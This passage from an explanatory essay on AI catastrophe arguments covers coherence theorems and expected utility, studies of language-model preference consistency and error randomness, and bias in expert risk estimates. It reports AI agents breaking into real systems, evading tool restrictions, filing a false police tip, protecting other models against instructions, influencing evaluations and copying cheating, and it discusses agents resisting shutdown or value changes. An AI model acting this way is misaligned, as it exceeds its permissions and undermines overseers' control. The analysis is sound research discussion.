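Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent can be exploited unless it maximises expected utility. Later writers, including Yudkowsky, used this idea to predict what advanced AI will be like. In Tarsney's summary, agents that don't maximise expected utility suffer sure losses, which training or competition penalises until such agents disappear. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, and assumes expected utility mainly because it is the standard theory.

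### Options that an agent cannot rank

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) objects that none of the theorems people cite supports the prediction that advanced AI systems will be rational agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve sure losses. Some other theorems do, but they concern an agent's beliefs about probabilities or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive. The money-pump arguments need extra assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of these is probably false.

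Thornley argues mainly against completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. But they might still prefer neither, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

No utility function can describe this person's preferences. They don't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, so the album's utility must be at least as high as that of the egg plus a dollar. The egg plus a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone. The album must therefore have a higher utility than the egg, but the person doesn't prefer the album to the egg.

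A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the album in exchange for the egg, and then offering the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. The person has no preference against either trade, so they might accept both and end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg, they keep the album instead of paying a dollar to get the egg back. This rule doesn't make them act against any preference, because they never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that this works generally for agents whose strict preferences are transitive, who know which trades are coming, and who can plan ahead. (If an agent doesn't know which trades are coming, it may lose because it lacks information, not because of its preferences.) According to *Beyond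 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since developed a formal choice rule that gives agents with incomplete preferences the same protection.

Preferential gaps could be useful for safety. In the earlier shutdown example, raising the value of a task from 1 to 10 made an agent resist its owner. An agent with a wide enough gap between finishing the task and accepting shutdown would not prefer to resist, even at the higher value. It would not prefer to accept shutdown either, so its makers would still have to make sure it didn't arbitrarily choose to resist.

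A reader commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the post defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and prefers Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour has a particular kind of coherence. That definition seems reasonable, and an agent with circular preferences clearly does have a problem. But this isn't enough to support the prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, because an agent with preferential gaps can avoid a sure loss without maximising expected utility.

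### Whether training would remove exploitable agents

Even when an agent is vulnerable to a money pump, its developers may have little reason to fix the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Bales's argument that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have large drawbacks for an agent and only small benefits. The holiday agent loses money only if it meets a trader who knows its preferences, has the right tickets and wants to cheat it. People more often exploit each other by lying, making threats or knowing more about the market, and a perfectly consistent agent is still vulnerable to all of these. A developer with limited time might do better to teach the agent to recognise fraud than to make its preferences consistent.

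Consistency can also require an impractical amount of calculation. An agent that tried to work out the probability and value of every possible consequence of a decision would never finish, so any real agent has to take shortcuts.

Some successful organisations have circular preferences. Suppose a company's three directors rank plans A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In majority votes between pairs of plans, the board will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, like the holiday agent. Many boards decide by majority vote, and fierce competition between companies hasn't ended the practice.

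These points count against the claim that training will remove every inconsistency, but not against the weaker claim that training tends to remove inconsistencies that are damaging and come up often. For example, an agent's owners would soon notice if it kept paying to swap holiday tickets.

Developers can also reward things other than good outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers whether AI systems with absolute constraints would learn to drop them and maximise expected value instead. According to the paper, coherence arguments assume that reward depends only on the value of outcomes. If developers also reward a system for keeping to its constraints, training does not push it to drop them.

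Another problem with using expected utility to predict behaviour is that it can describe any behaviour. For example, the holiday agent may most value having a Paris ticket on Monday, a Rome ticket on Tuesday and an Athens ticket on Wednesday, in which case it isn't confused and spent its $3 well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function. To predict danger, we need to know what an AI wants and how steadily it pursues those goals. Carlsmith's argument for danger, which doesn't rely on expected utility, survives most of these objections.

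### Whether larger models are more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeating each question with the order reversed.

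Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had circular preferences among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) less than 1% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a model choosing at random. They also fitted a utility function to some of each model's answers and used it to predict others, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Expected utility theory requires an agent to value a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, and larger models came closer to doing this.

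Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as Bostrom would predict. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is some evidence against the fear that more capable models will want to take over. All of these results come from the models' answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the answers opposing changes to the models' values don't show that the models would resist such changes.

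Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that this overstates how coherent models are. If a model would rather have a pleasant flat than a new car, it should also choose a better flat over the car. They took outcomes from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and kept 100 of these "ladders" after several checks. They then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating every question 20 times. A model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

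On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1% of the time. When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, such as two flats, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, but this didn't reliably carry over to their choices between flats and cars.

Size was a poor guide to consistency. Of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the middle-sized one did best, and letting a model reason before it answered helped more than making it larger:

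| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a harsh test. A model fails if it picks one flat over the car 10 times out of 20 and a slightly better flat only 9 times. Ajayi and colleagues also found that most results followed a clear trend, with some dips along the way. So the two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Models' preferences mostly point in one direction, but the details are unreliable, especially on subjects such as religion and personal freedom, where the people whose writing the models learned from disagree.

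Both studies asked models about imaginary outcomes, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity. Salib and Goldstein, who proposed letting AI systems make contracts, were among the project's supervisors.

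Part of this trend comes from some models' tendency to pick an option because of its position in the list, which can make their choices cyclical. Without the models that did this most, the correlation weakened to −0.60. In a separate test with professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues think the figures for all the models are more representative, because a model swayed by the order of its options is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair, but the weaker correlations suggest that some of the improvement comes from models becoming less sensitive to option order rather than developing deeper values.

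The models also had preferences that nobody seems to have intended. When a task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, they tended to choose the shorter version, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. This shows that training can produce fairly stable preferences by accident, though these ones are not sinister.

It is less clear that such preferences work as goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models made consistent choices between outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

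Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since the judges preferred their work about 77% of the time when the researchers had stressed how important it was to perform well.

A person who badly wanted an outcome would normally work harder to get it. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or perhaps they treat a question about their preferences as just another question. Either way, Zhou and Ackerman give us good reason not to read a model's questionnaire answers as a list of its goals.

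### Systematic and random errors

An AI that fails because it has the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, whereas a muddled AI should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to split models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance.

Suppose three machines each try twice to fill a tank with exactly 100 litres. A machine's error is the average squared distance between its results and 100. The systematic part of this error is the squared distance between the machine's average result and 100, and the random part measures how widely its results spread around that average.

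| Machine | Litres | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 90, 90 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Short and erratic | 80, 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the random share "error-incoherence". They measured it by giving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba the same questions many times, usually at least 30. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

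The random share rose the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, partly because models think for longer about harder questions. But even among answers to the same question, those that followed longer reasoning had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate.

Model size had a mixed effect. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, a smaller share of the larger models' errors on easy questions was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, systematic errors shrank faster than random ones, so the models seemed to learn the goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

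Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This goes beyond what they measured. A larger random share of error doesn't mean more random errors, or less danger from systematic ones. Suppose a small model's error is 60 systematic and 40 random, and a larger model's is 10 systematic and 20 random. The random share has risen from 40% to 67% even though both kinds of error have fallen. The share can also fall while both kinds rise, so we can't judge from it alone how dangerous a model's remaining systematic errors are.

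*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the study switches between a technical and an ordinary meaning of "incoherence". Replying to the post, one of the study's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion. The study measured whether a model makes the same errors across separate attempts, not whether it sticks to one plan within an attempt. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models themselves.

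An agent that behaves inconsistently across runs can still be dangerous if it carries out its plans skilfully. Suppose an agent skilfully tries to escape its owner's control in one run out of a thousand. Its behaviour across runs would look random, and it would seem safe most of the time. But if a company ran it a million times, it would make about a thousand skilled attempts to escape.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the rewards behind them were badly chosen. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with the boat that drove in circles, the systematic part could dominate as models improve. The study therefore provides the least evidence about badly chosen rewards, which are the main worry of people who fear AI.

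### What AI agents did in 2026

The incidents that AI companies reported in 2026 also provide evidence from agents doing real tasks, though they are harder to interpret than experiments. In each incident, the agent could have been competently pursuing a goal, confused, or imitating something it had seen people or other agents do.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between them. Breaking in takes skill, so the models appear to have acted competently. They seem to have pursued roughly the kind of goal the testers gave them, but against the wrong targets.

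In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes cases it has found involving its model Claude, which it says had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. These actions also look like the pursuit of a goal, because each time the agent met an obstacle to its task and found a way round it.

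Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The Indian news agency IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told a local police department about a homicide case, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, and left the fields for a name and contact details empty. It is hard to see what goal this would serve. The model may have been imitating the way people fill in such forms.

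OpenAI also published cases of its agents misbehaving. IANS says the incidents the two companies disclosed in 2026 included attempts to hack other organisations' websites. Such attempts involve several steps toward one end, which again suggests a goal. But companies disclose the cases they notice, and an agent that breaks into a website is much easier to notice than one that gets sidetracked and achieves nothing. The published cases may therefore make agents look more purposeful than they usually are.

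Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, supports a middle position. Anthropic did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. This is roughly what we would expect from an agent that cares a lot about its current task and has no larger plan. In other case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that went against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Those cases are harder to explain as too much focus on the task, though a model trained on many stories about loyal robots might protect another model because a robot in a story would.

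A November 2026 study by Sumer Vaid found that cheating spreads among AI agents, and imitation also seems to be part of the explanation. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes shouldn't start to cheat merely because its neighbour does. But it might learn from its neighbour that a trick works, which a perfectly rational agent would want to know. An agent that copied cheating even when it brought no benefit would be better evidence of imitation.

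When AI agents imitate one another, whatever the reason, their behavior becomes harder to predict from their goals and easier to predict from what the agents around them do. Imitation could also turn one agent's random lapse into a systematic problem if hundreds of others copy it.

### Harm from incoherent systems

If advanced AI systems are incoherent, the argument from power-seeking is weaker. Taking control of the world would presumably require a long plan, much of it secret. An agent with a 99% chance of staying on course at each step of a 100-step plan has only about a 37% chance of completing it. An agent that forgot why it was hiding something, or decided halfway through to do something else, would probably give itself away.

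But the same unreliability would stop the agent from running a factory, so companies have strong reasons to fix it. If they caught nine out of ten errors, the chance of completing 100 steps would rise to about 90%. This would help the agent pursue good and bad goals alike. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced random errors but left systematic ones unchanged. Since developers are trying to reduce incoherence, we should be wary of relying on it for safety.

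An incoherent system can also do great harm without any plan. Health, for example, has the good goal of keeping residents unharmed, but it could still make random mistakes. If it controlled the chemical plants in 1,000 towns and opened the wrong valve in each town on one night in a thousand, an average of one town would have an accident every night.

Engineers can reduce errors of this kind by voting. If each plant used three copies of Health and opened a valve only when at least two agreed, and if the copies made their mistakes independently, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from one in a thousand to about three in a million. Voting would help much less if the copies shared a blind spot or copied each other's mistakes. It would not restrain Output, whose only goal is tonnes, because all three copies would vote to keep the plant running. The vote also has to happen before the valve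 opens, since an agent acting in the real world often can't undo what it has done.

Random accidents seem less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a hostile plan would be, because a system that has made a mistake doesn't usually try to stop people from correcting it. But a single error could be enough if the system controlled nuclear weapons or was working with a dangerous virus, and many small failures could do lasting damage if people had come to depend on AI for food, power and medicine. Incoherence would probably make the worst outcomes less likely, but many catastrophes that humanity would survive would still be possible.

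In 2026, Dario Amodei took a position between the two extremes. He thinks the classic argument for AI catastrophe assumes an agent that is too single-minded, but that the danger remains without this assumption. The incidents of that year suggest one way this could be true. An agent can do damage by pursuing an assigned task single-mindedly for a few hours and working around whatever is in its way, even if it then moves on to an unrelated task. The harm it can do depends on how capable it is, how long the task lasts and how much access its owners have given it, and companies are trying to increase all three.

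## Whose judgement of the risk is distorted?

No AI agent has caused a global catastrophe, so people have to judge the risk by imagining one, asking experts or making comparisons with past events. Psychologists have found systematic errors in all three. If Pinker is right that people project their own drives onto machines, that error makes AI look more dangerous than it is, though other errors make it look safer.

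Yudkowsky (2008) collected many of the relevant experiments in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. Yudkowsky is among the most worried people in this debate, but hardly any of the experiments involved AI, and the results give both sides reason to doubt their own judgement.

### Stories that feel likelier than they are

In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though every future that fits the second description also fits the first. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and it can happen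 because an added detail makes a story more convincing without making it more probable.

People also make this mistake when thinking about their own money. In another study that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, and another would pay only $7.44 to cover the whole trip, including that flight.

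Detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe, such as *AI 2027*, can lead to the same error, because a reader who finds one gripping may mistake that feeling for evidence. Yudkowsky also complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical precedents, and that people who discuss extinction often take their categories and options from fiction.

Detailed reassurances can mislead in the same way. Suppose someone says that AI is safe because companies will test each model, monitors will catch any that misbehave, and governments will step in if the monitors fail to act. If safety depends on every part of this plan working, each added part is another way to fail, even though it makes the plan sound more thorough. People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of things will all go right. Seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed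 only 48% of the time. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, so someone who considers seven routes to disaster one at a time, and finds each unlikely, may end up too calm.

The philosopher Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, thinks that Bostrom's readers are prone to a different mistake. Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had formed the goal of exterminating humanity, but not the claim that a superintelligence is likely to form that goal. If people would lose such a contest 95% of the time, but the chance of its starting is 1%, the risk is just under 1%. After several chapters in which humans lose, a reader may remember only the 95% and overestimate the risk.

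Agar is right that these claims are different, though an AI could also destroy people as a side effect of some other goal. His reason for thinking the first probability low is less convincing. He expects progress in AI to make it controllable, much as progress in batteries should give electric cars a longer range. But researchers can't measure an AI's goals as well as anyone can measure a car's range by driving it until it stops.

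### Numbers with little behind them

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. This figure expresses his confidence after weighing various arguments, and someone else could weigh the same arguments and say 1%. An insurer can estimate the accident rate for a certain kind of driver from records of thousands of such drivers, but Hubinger has no records of other civilisations that built superintelligence.

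The number is still useful. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano spoke that month of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. One listener might take this to mean 2% and another 40%, and both could agree with Christiano without noticing that they disagreed with each other. A number prevents this kind of misunderstanding, but it does harm when people take it for a measurement.

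Numbers can also spread for reasons unrelated to evidence. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though they thought the wheel was random. Psychologists call this anchoring. A figure from an expert would probably influence people at least as much.

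The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes how the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, about Hubinger's estimate. Hinton called it "not unreasonable". Viewers heard two experts, but only one of them had chosen the number. (Hinton had given his own range of 10% to 50% in 2023, so he was probably not just following Hubinger.)

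### Who becomes an expert

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely than others to study the danger for a living. Suppose 1,000 researchers look at the same evidence and estimate the risk at around 5%, with some variation partly because some are more anxious by temperament. If the 50 with the highest estimates go into AI safety, a journalist who interviews only safety specialists will hear estimates far above 5%, even if none of the 50 knows anything the others don't.

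The same thing can happen with surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds, warns that experts who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than other experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme case, because it surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap is probably due to who chose to attend.

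Selection also works in the other direction. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build may refuse to work on it, or resign as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic. Those who stay tend to be less worried, or at least more hopeful that their own company will handle the danger well.

### Why people might neglect the danger

In the best-known experiment on scope neglect, researchers told three groups that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to save the birds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

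Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how that picture makes them feel. The number of birds barely affects the picture. Studies of human deaths have found the same pattern. When researchers described a risk from drinking water as 600 times deadlier, people were willing to pay only about four times as much to remove it. If fear works like this, a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people won't feel much worse than one that would kill eight million.

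Yudkowsky thinks talk of extinction can even push people into a different way of thinking. He describes people who would never hurt a child but who hear about extinction and say that "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive".

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how bad people think extinction would be. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because it also destroys humanity's future should choose the second.

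Most people chose the first. The researchers then varied the question for other groups:

| What participants considered | British sample choosing the second difference | American sample choosing the second difference |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
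| People die, and survivors would have gone on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to think about the future unless somebody mentions it. The jump from 23% to 50% after a short reminder suggests that many people hadn't thought carefully about their original answers. But it isn't clearly a mistake to care more about people who are alive now than about people who might never exist, and some philosophers defend that view after much reflection.

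The participants were not indifferent to extinction either. In an earlier part of the study, Americans tended to say that reducing the risk of extinction was more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care. People may care a great deal about it when a researcher asks them but seldom think about it otherwise. None of these answers concerned how likely extinction is.

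People judge likelihood largely from experience. Yudkowsky cites research on people who live on flood plains and refuse flood insurance even when the government sells it for much less than it is worth. They seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods, which encourages people to build on the plain. The rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly damage goes up.

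AI incidents could have a similar effect. If the worst thing an AI agent has done so far is break into a few websites, people may come to assume that agents can't do anything worse. If companies become good at preventing small failures, people may trust AI with more important work, and a large failure would then do more harm.

Humanity also can't have any memory of its own extinction. If a hundred planets each faced a 50% chance of their inhabitants going extinct, and another hundred each faced a 1% chance, the survivors in both groups could truthfully say that they had never gone extinct. Our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and it is weaker still for a danger that didn't exist until recently. But the lack of a precedent isn't evidence of danger either, because most things that have never happened will not happen in the future.

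People's feelings about AI may matter more than any of this. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and plentiful but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most of us would want to wait. Some AI researchers describe their own field in similar terms, but the public reaction is much milder. Wiggins suggests that people associate the word "nuclear" with bombs and meltdowns, but mostly think of AI as a convenient tool.

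In experiments Yudkowsky describes, people who learned that a technology had large benefits also came to think it less risky, though they had been told nothing about its risks. Yudkowsky admits he once did the same. He expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". More than a billion people now use AI, and many find it helpful, so this error could be widespread. Someone who detests AI companies could make the opposite error, by letting anger about plagiarism or layoffs raise their estimate of the risk of extinction.

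Knowing about biases doesn't reliably improve a person's judgement. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and those who knew most about politics did this more, because they could think of more objections. Someone who learns about biases but looks for them only in opponents becomes harder to persuade without becoming better informed.

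### What happened when forecasters competed

Researchers can study who is biased by asking people for forecasts and checking them. The largest attempt on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave forecasts, argued in teams, and then revised their forecasts.

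The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasion, but the gap hardly narrowed.

Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions. When the institute scored these in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. But forecasters who did better on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried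 about the long term.

Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the following 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Late in 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

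People who were wrong about AI progress are not necessarily wrong about catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 2% chance that it would cause extinction if it arrived. The overall risk is then 0.4%. If rapid progress convinces the superforecaster that superintelligence is certain to arrive, the overall risk rises fivefold to 2%, which is still far below what Hubinger or Christiano believes. The rest of the disagreement is about what a superintelligence would do, and benchmark scores provide very little evidence about that.

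Faster progress could also change the 2%, since people would have less time to prepare. But Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. So a forecaster can badly underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still judge its effects on the world correctly, at least for a while.

The superforecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. In a spring 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public.

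In 2024 Rosenberg and colleagues at the same institute tried to find out why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree. They had 11 people from each camp read, talk and write about AI risk for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The sceptics had read and understood the arguments, so ignorance does not explain the disagreement. The two groups also had broadly similar expectations for the next few years. They looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer, but even the best candidates would have closed only a small part of the gap.

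The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Asked about a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of about 30% and the worried group about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and the world to change more slowly, and they wanted stronger evidence before accepting that anything so unusual would happen this century. Todd's results are more relevant to when powerful AI will arrive than to the other two points.

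### What AI researchers say

Superforecasters are few, and most of them don't work on AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the third survey in a series of four that began in 2016. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10% chance. The most recent survey, conducted in late 2024 and published in 2026, had 1,580 respondents. Alexander reports that over half of them put the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

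These surveys show that serious worry is common among people who know how AI works, but they are less informative about how large the risk is. In 2023 the median answer to one version of the extinction question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some people gave very high figures. IFLScience reported the 5% as a mean, which makes the respondents look less divided than they were. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad.

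The wording of the questions made a big difference. The 38% came from a question about how good or bad AI would be for humans, which listed extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Direct questions about extinction or disempowerment produced figures between 41% and 51%. Wording affected forecasts of timing much more. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines would be able to take over every human occupation only by 2116. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

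Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics think asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. The complaint has some merit, because a person who has never considered the matter may write 5% to mean "very unlikely". Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million has to be unusually confident to write it down.

Most of the people invited to take the surveys don't answer, and in 2023 only about 15% did. If 15 out of every 100 researchers reply and 8 of them give at least a 10% chance of disaster, the true number among all 100 could be anywhere from 8 to 93. It is unlikely to be near either end, but nobody can tell from the replies alone whether they overstate or understate it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys defends their methods against this and other misunderstandings.

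It is hard to check whether sceptics are missing from a survey of experts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that asked experts when they expected human-level AI. One invited expert refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", and the researchers worried that sceptics were staying away. They chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, and three then replied. None of the three expected human-level AI later than the average respondent did, but three people are too few to settle the matter, and this comparison covers only timing, not how they judged the risk.

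AI researchers also may not have studied the arguments about risk. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the chess robot that resists being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

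This result may arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Worried people like it because it suggests that sceptics haven't done the reading, but Rosenberg and colleagues found well-informed sceptics whose views barely changed after weeks of reading.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this policy while thinking the risk is fairly low. For example, someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction may well prefer to wait.

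### Who gains from the fear

Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and the claim that these inventions could end the world is part of the myth. He criticises journalists for assuming that the people who build the technology must know best.

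Other critics attribute more deliberate motives to AI companies that warn of extinction. The warnings can make AI seem capable enough to run a customer's business, and they may draw attention away from plagiarism. They might also lead to strict rules that leave the market to the few large companies that can afford to follow them.

Alexander replied to charges of this kind in October 2026. Many of the researchers in Grace's survey are academics with no link to the companies. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio are worried, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't.

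This is strong evidence that the leading worriers are sincere. It counts heavily against the theory of a marketing plot, but less against Ball's view that the industry has come to believe its own myth. A sincere belief can still be wrong, and it can suit the person who holds it. A chief executive who truly fears AI may find it easy to conclude that the safest course is for his own company to build it first.

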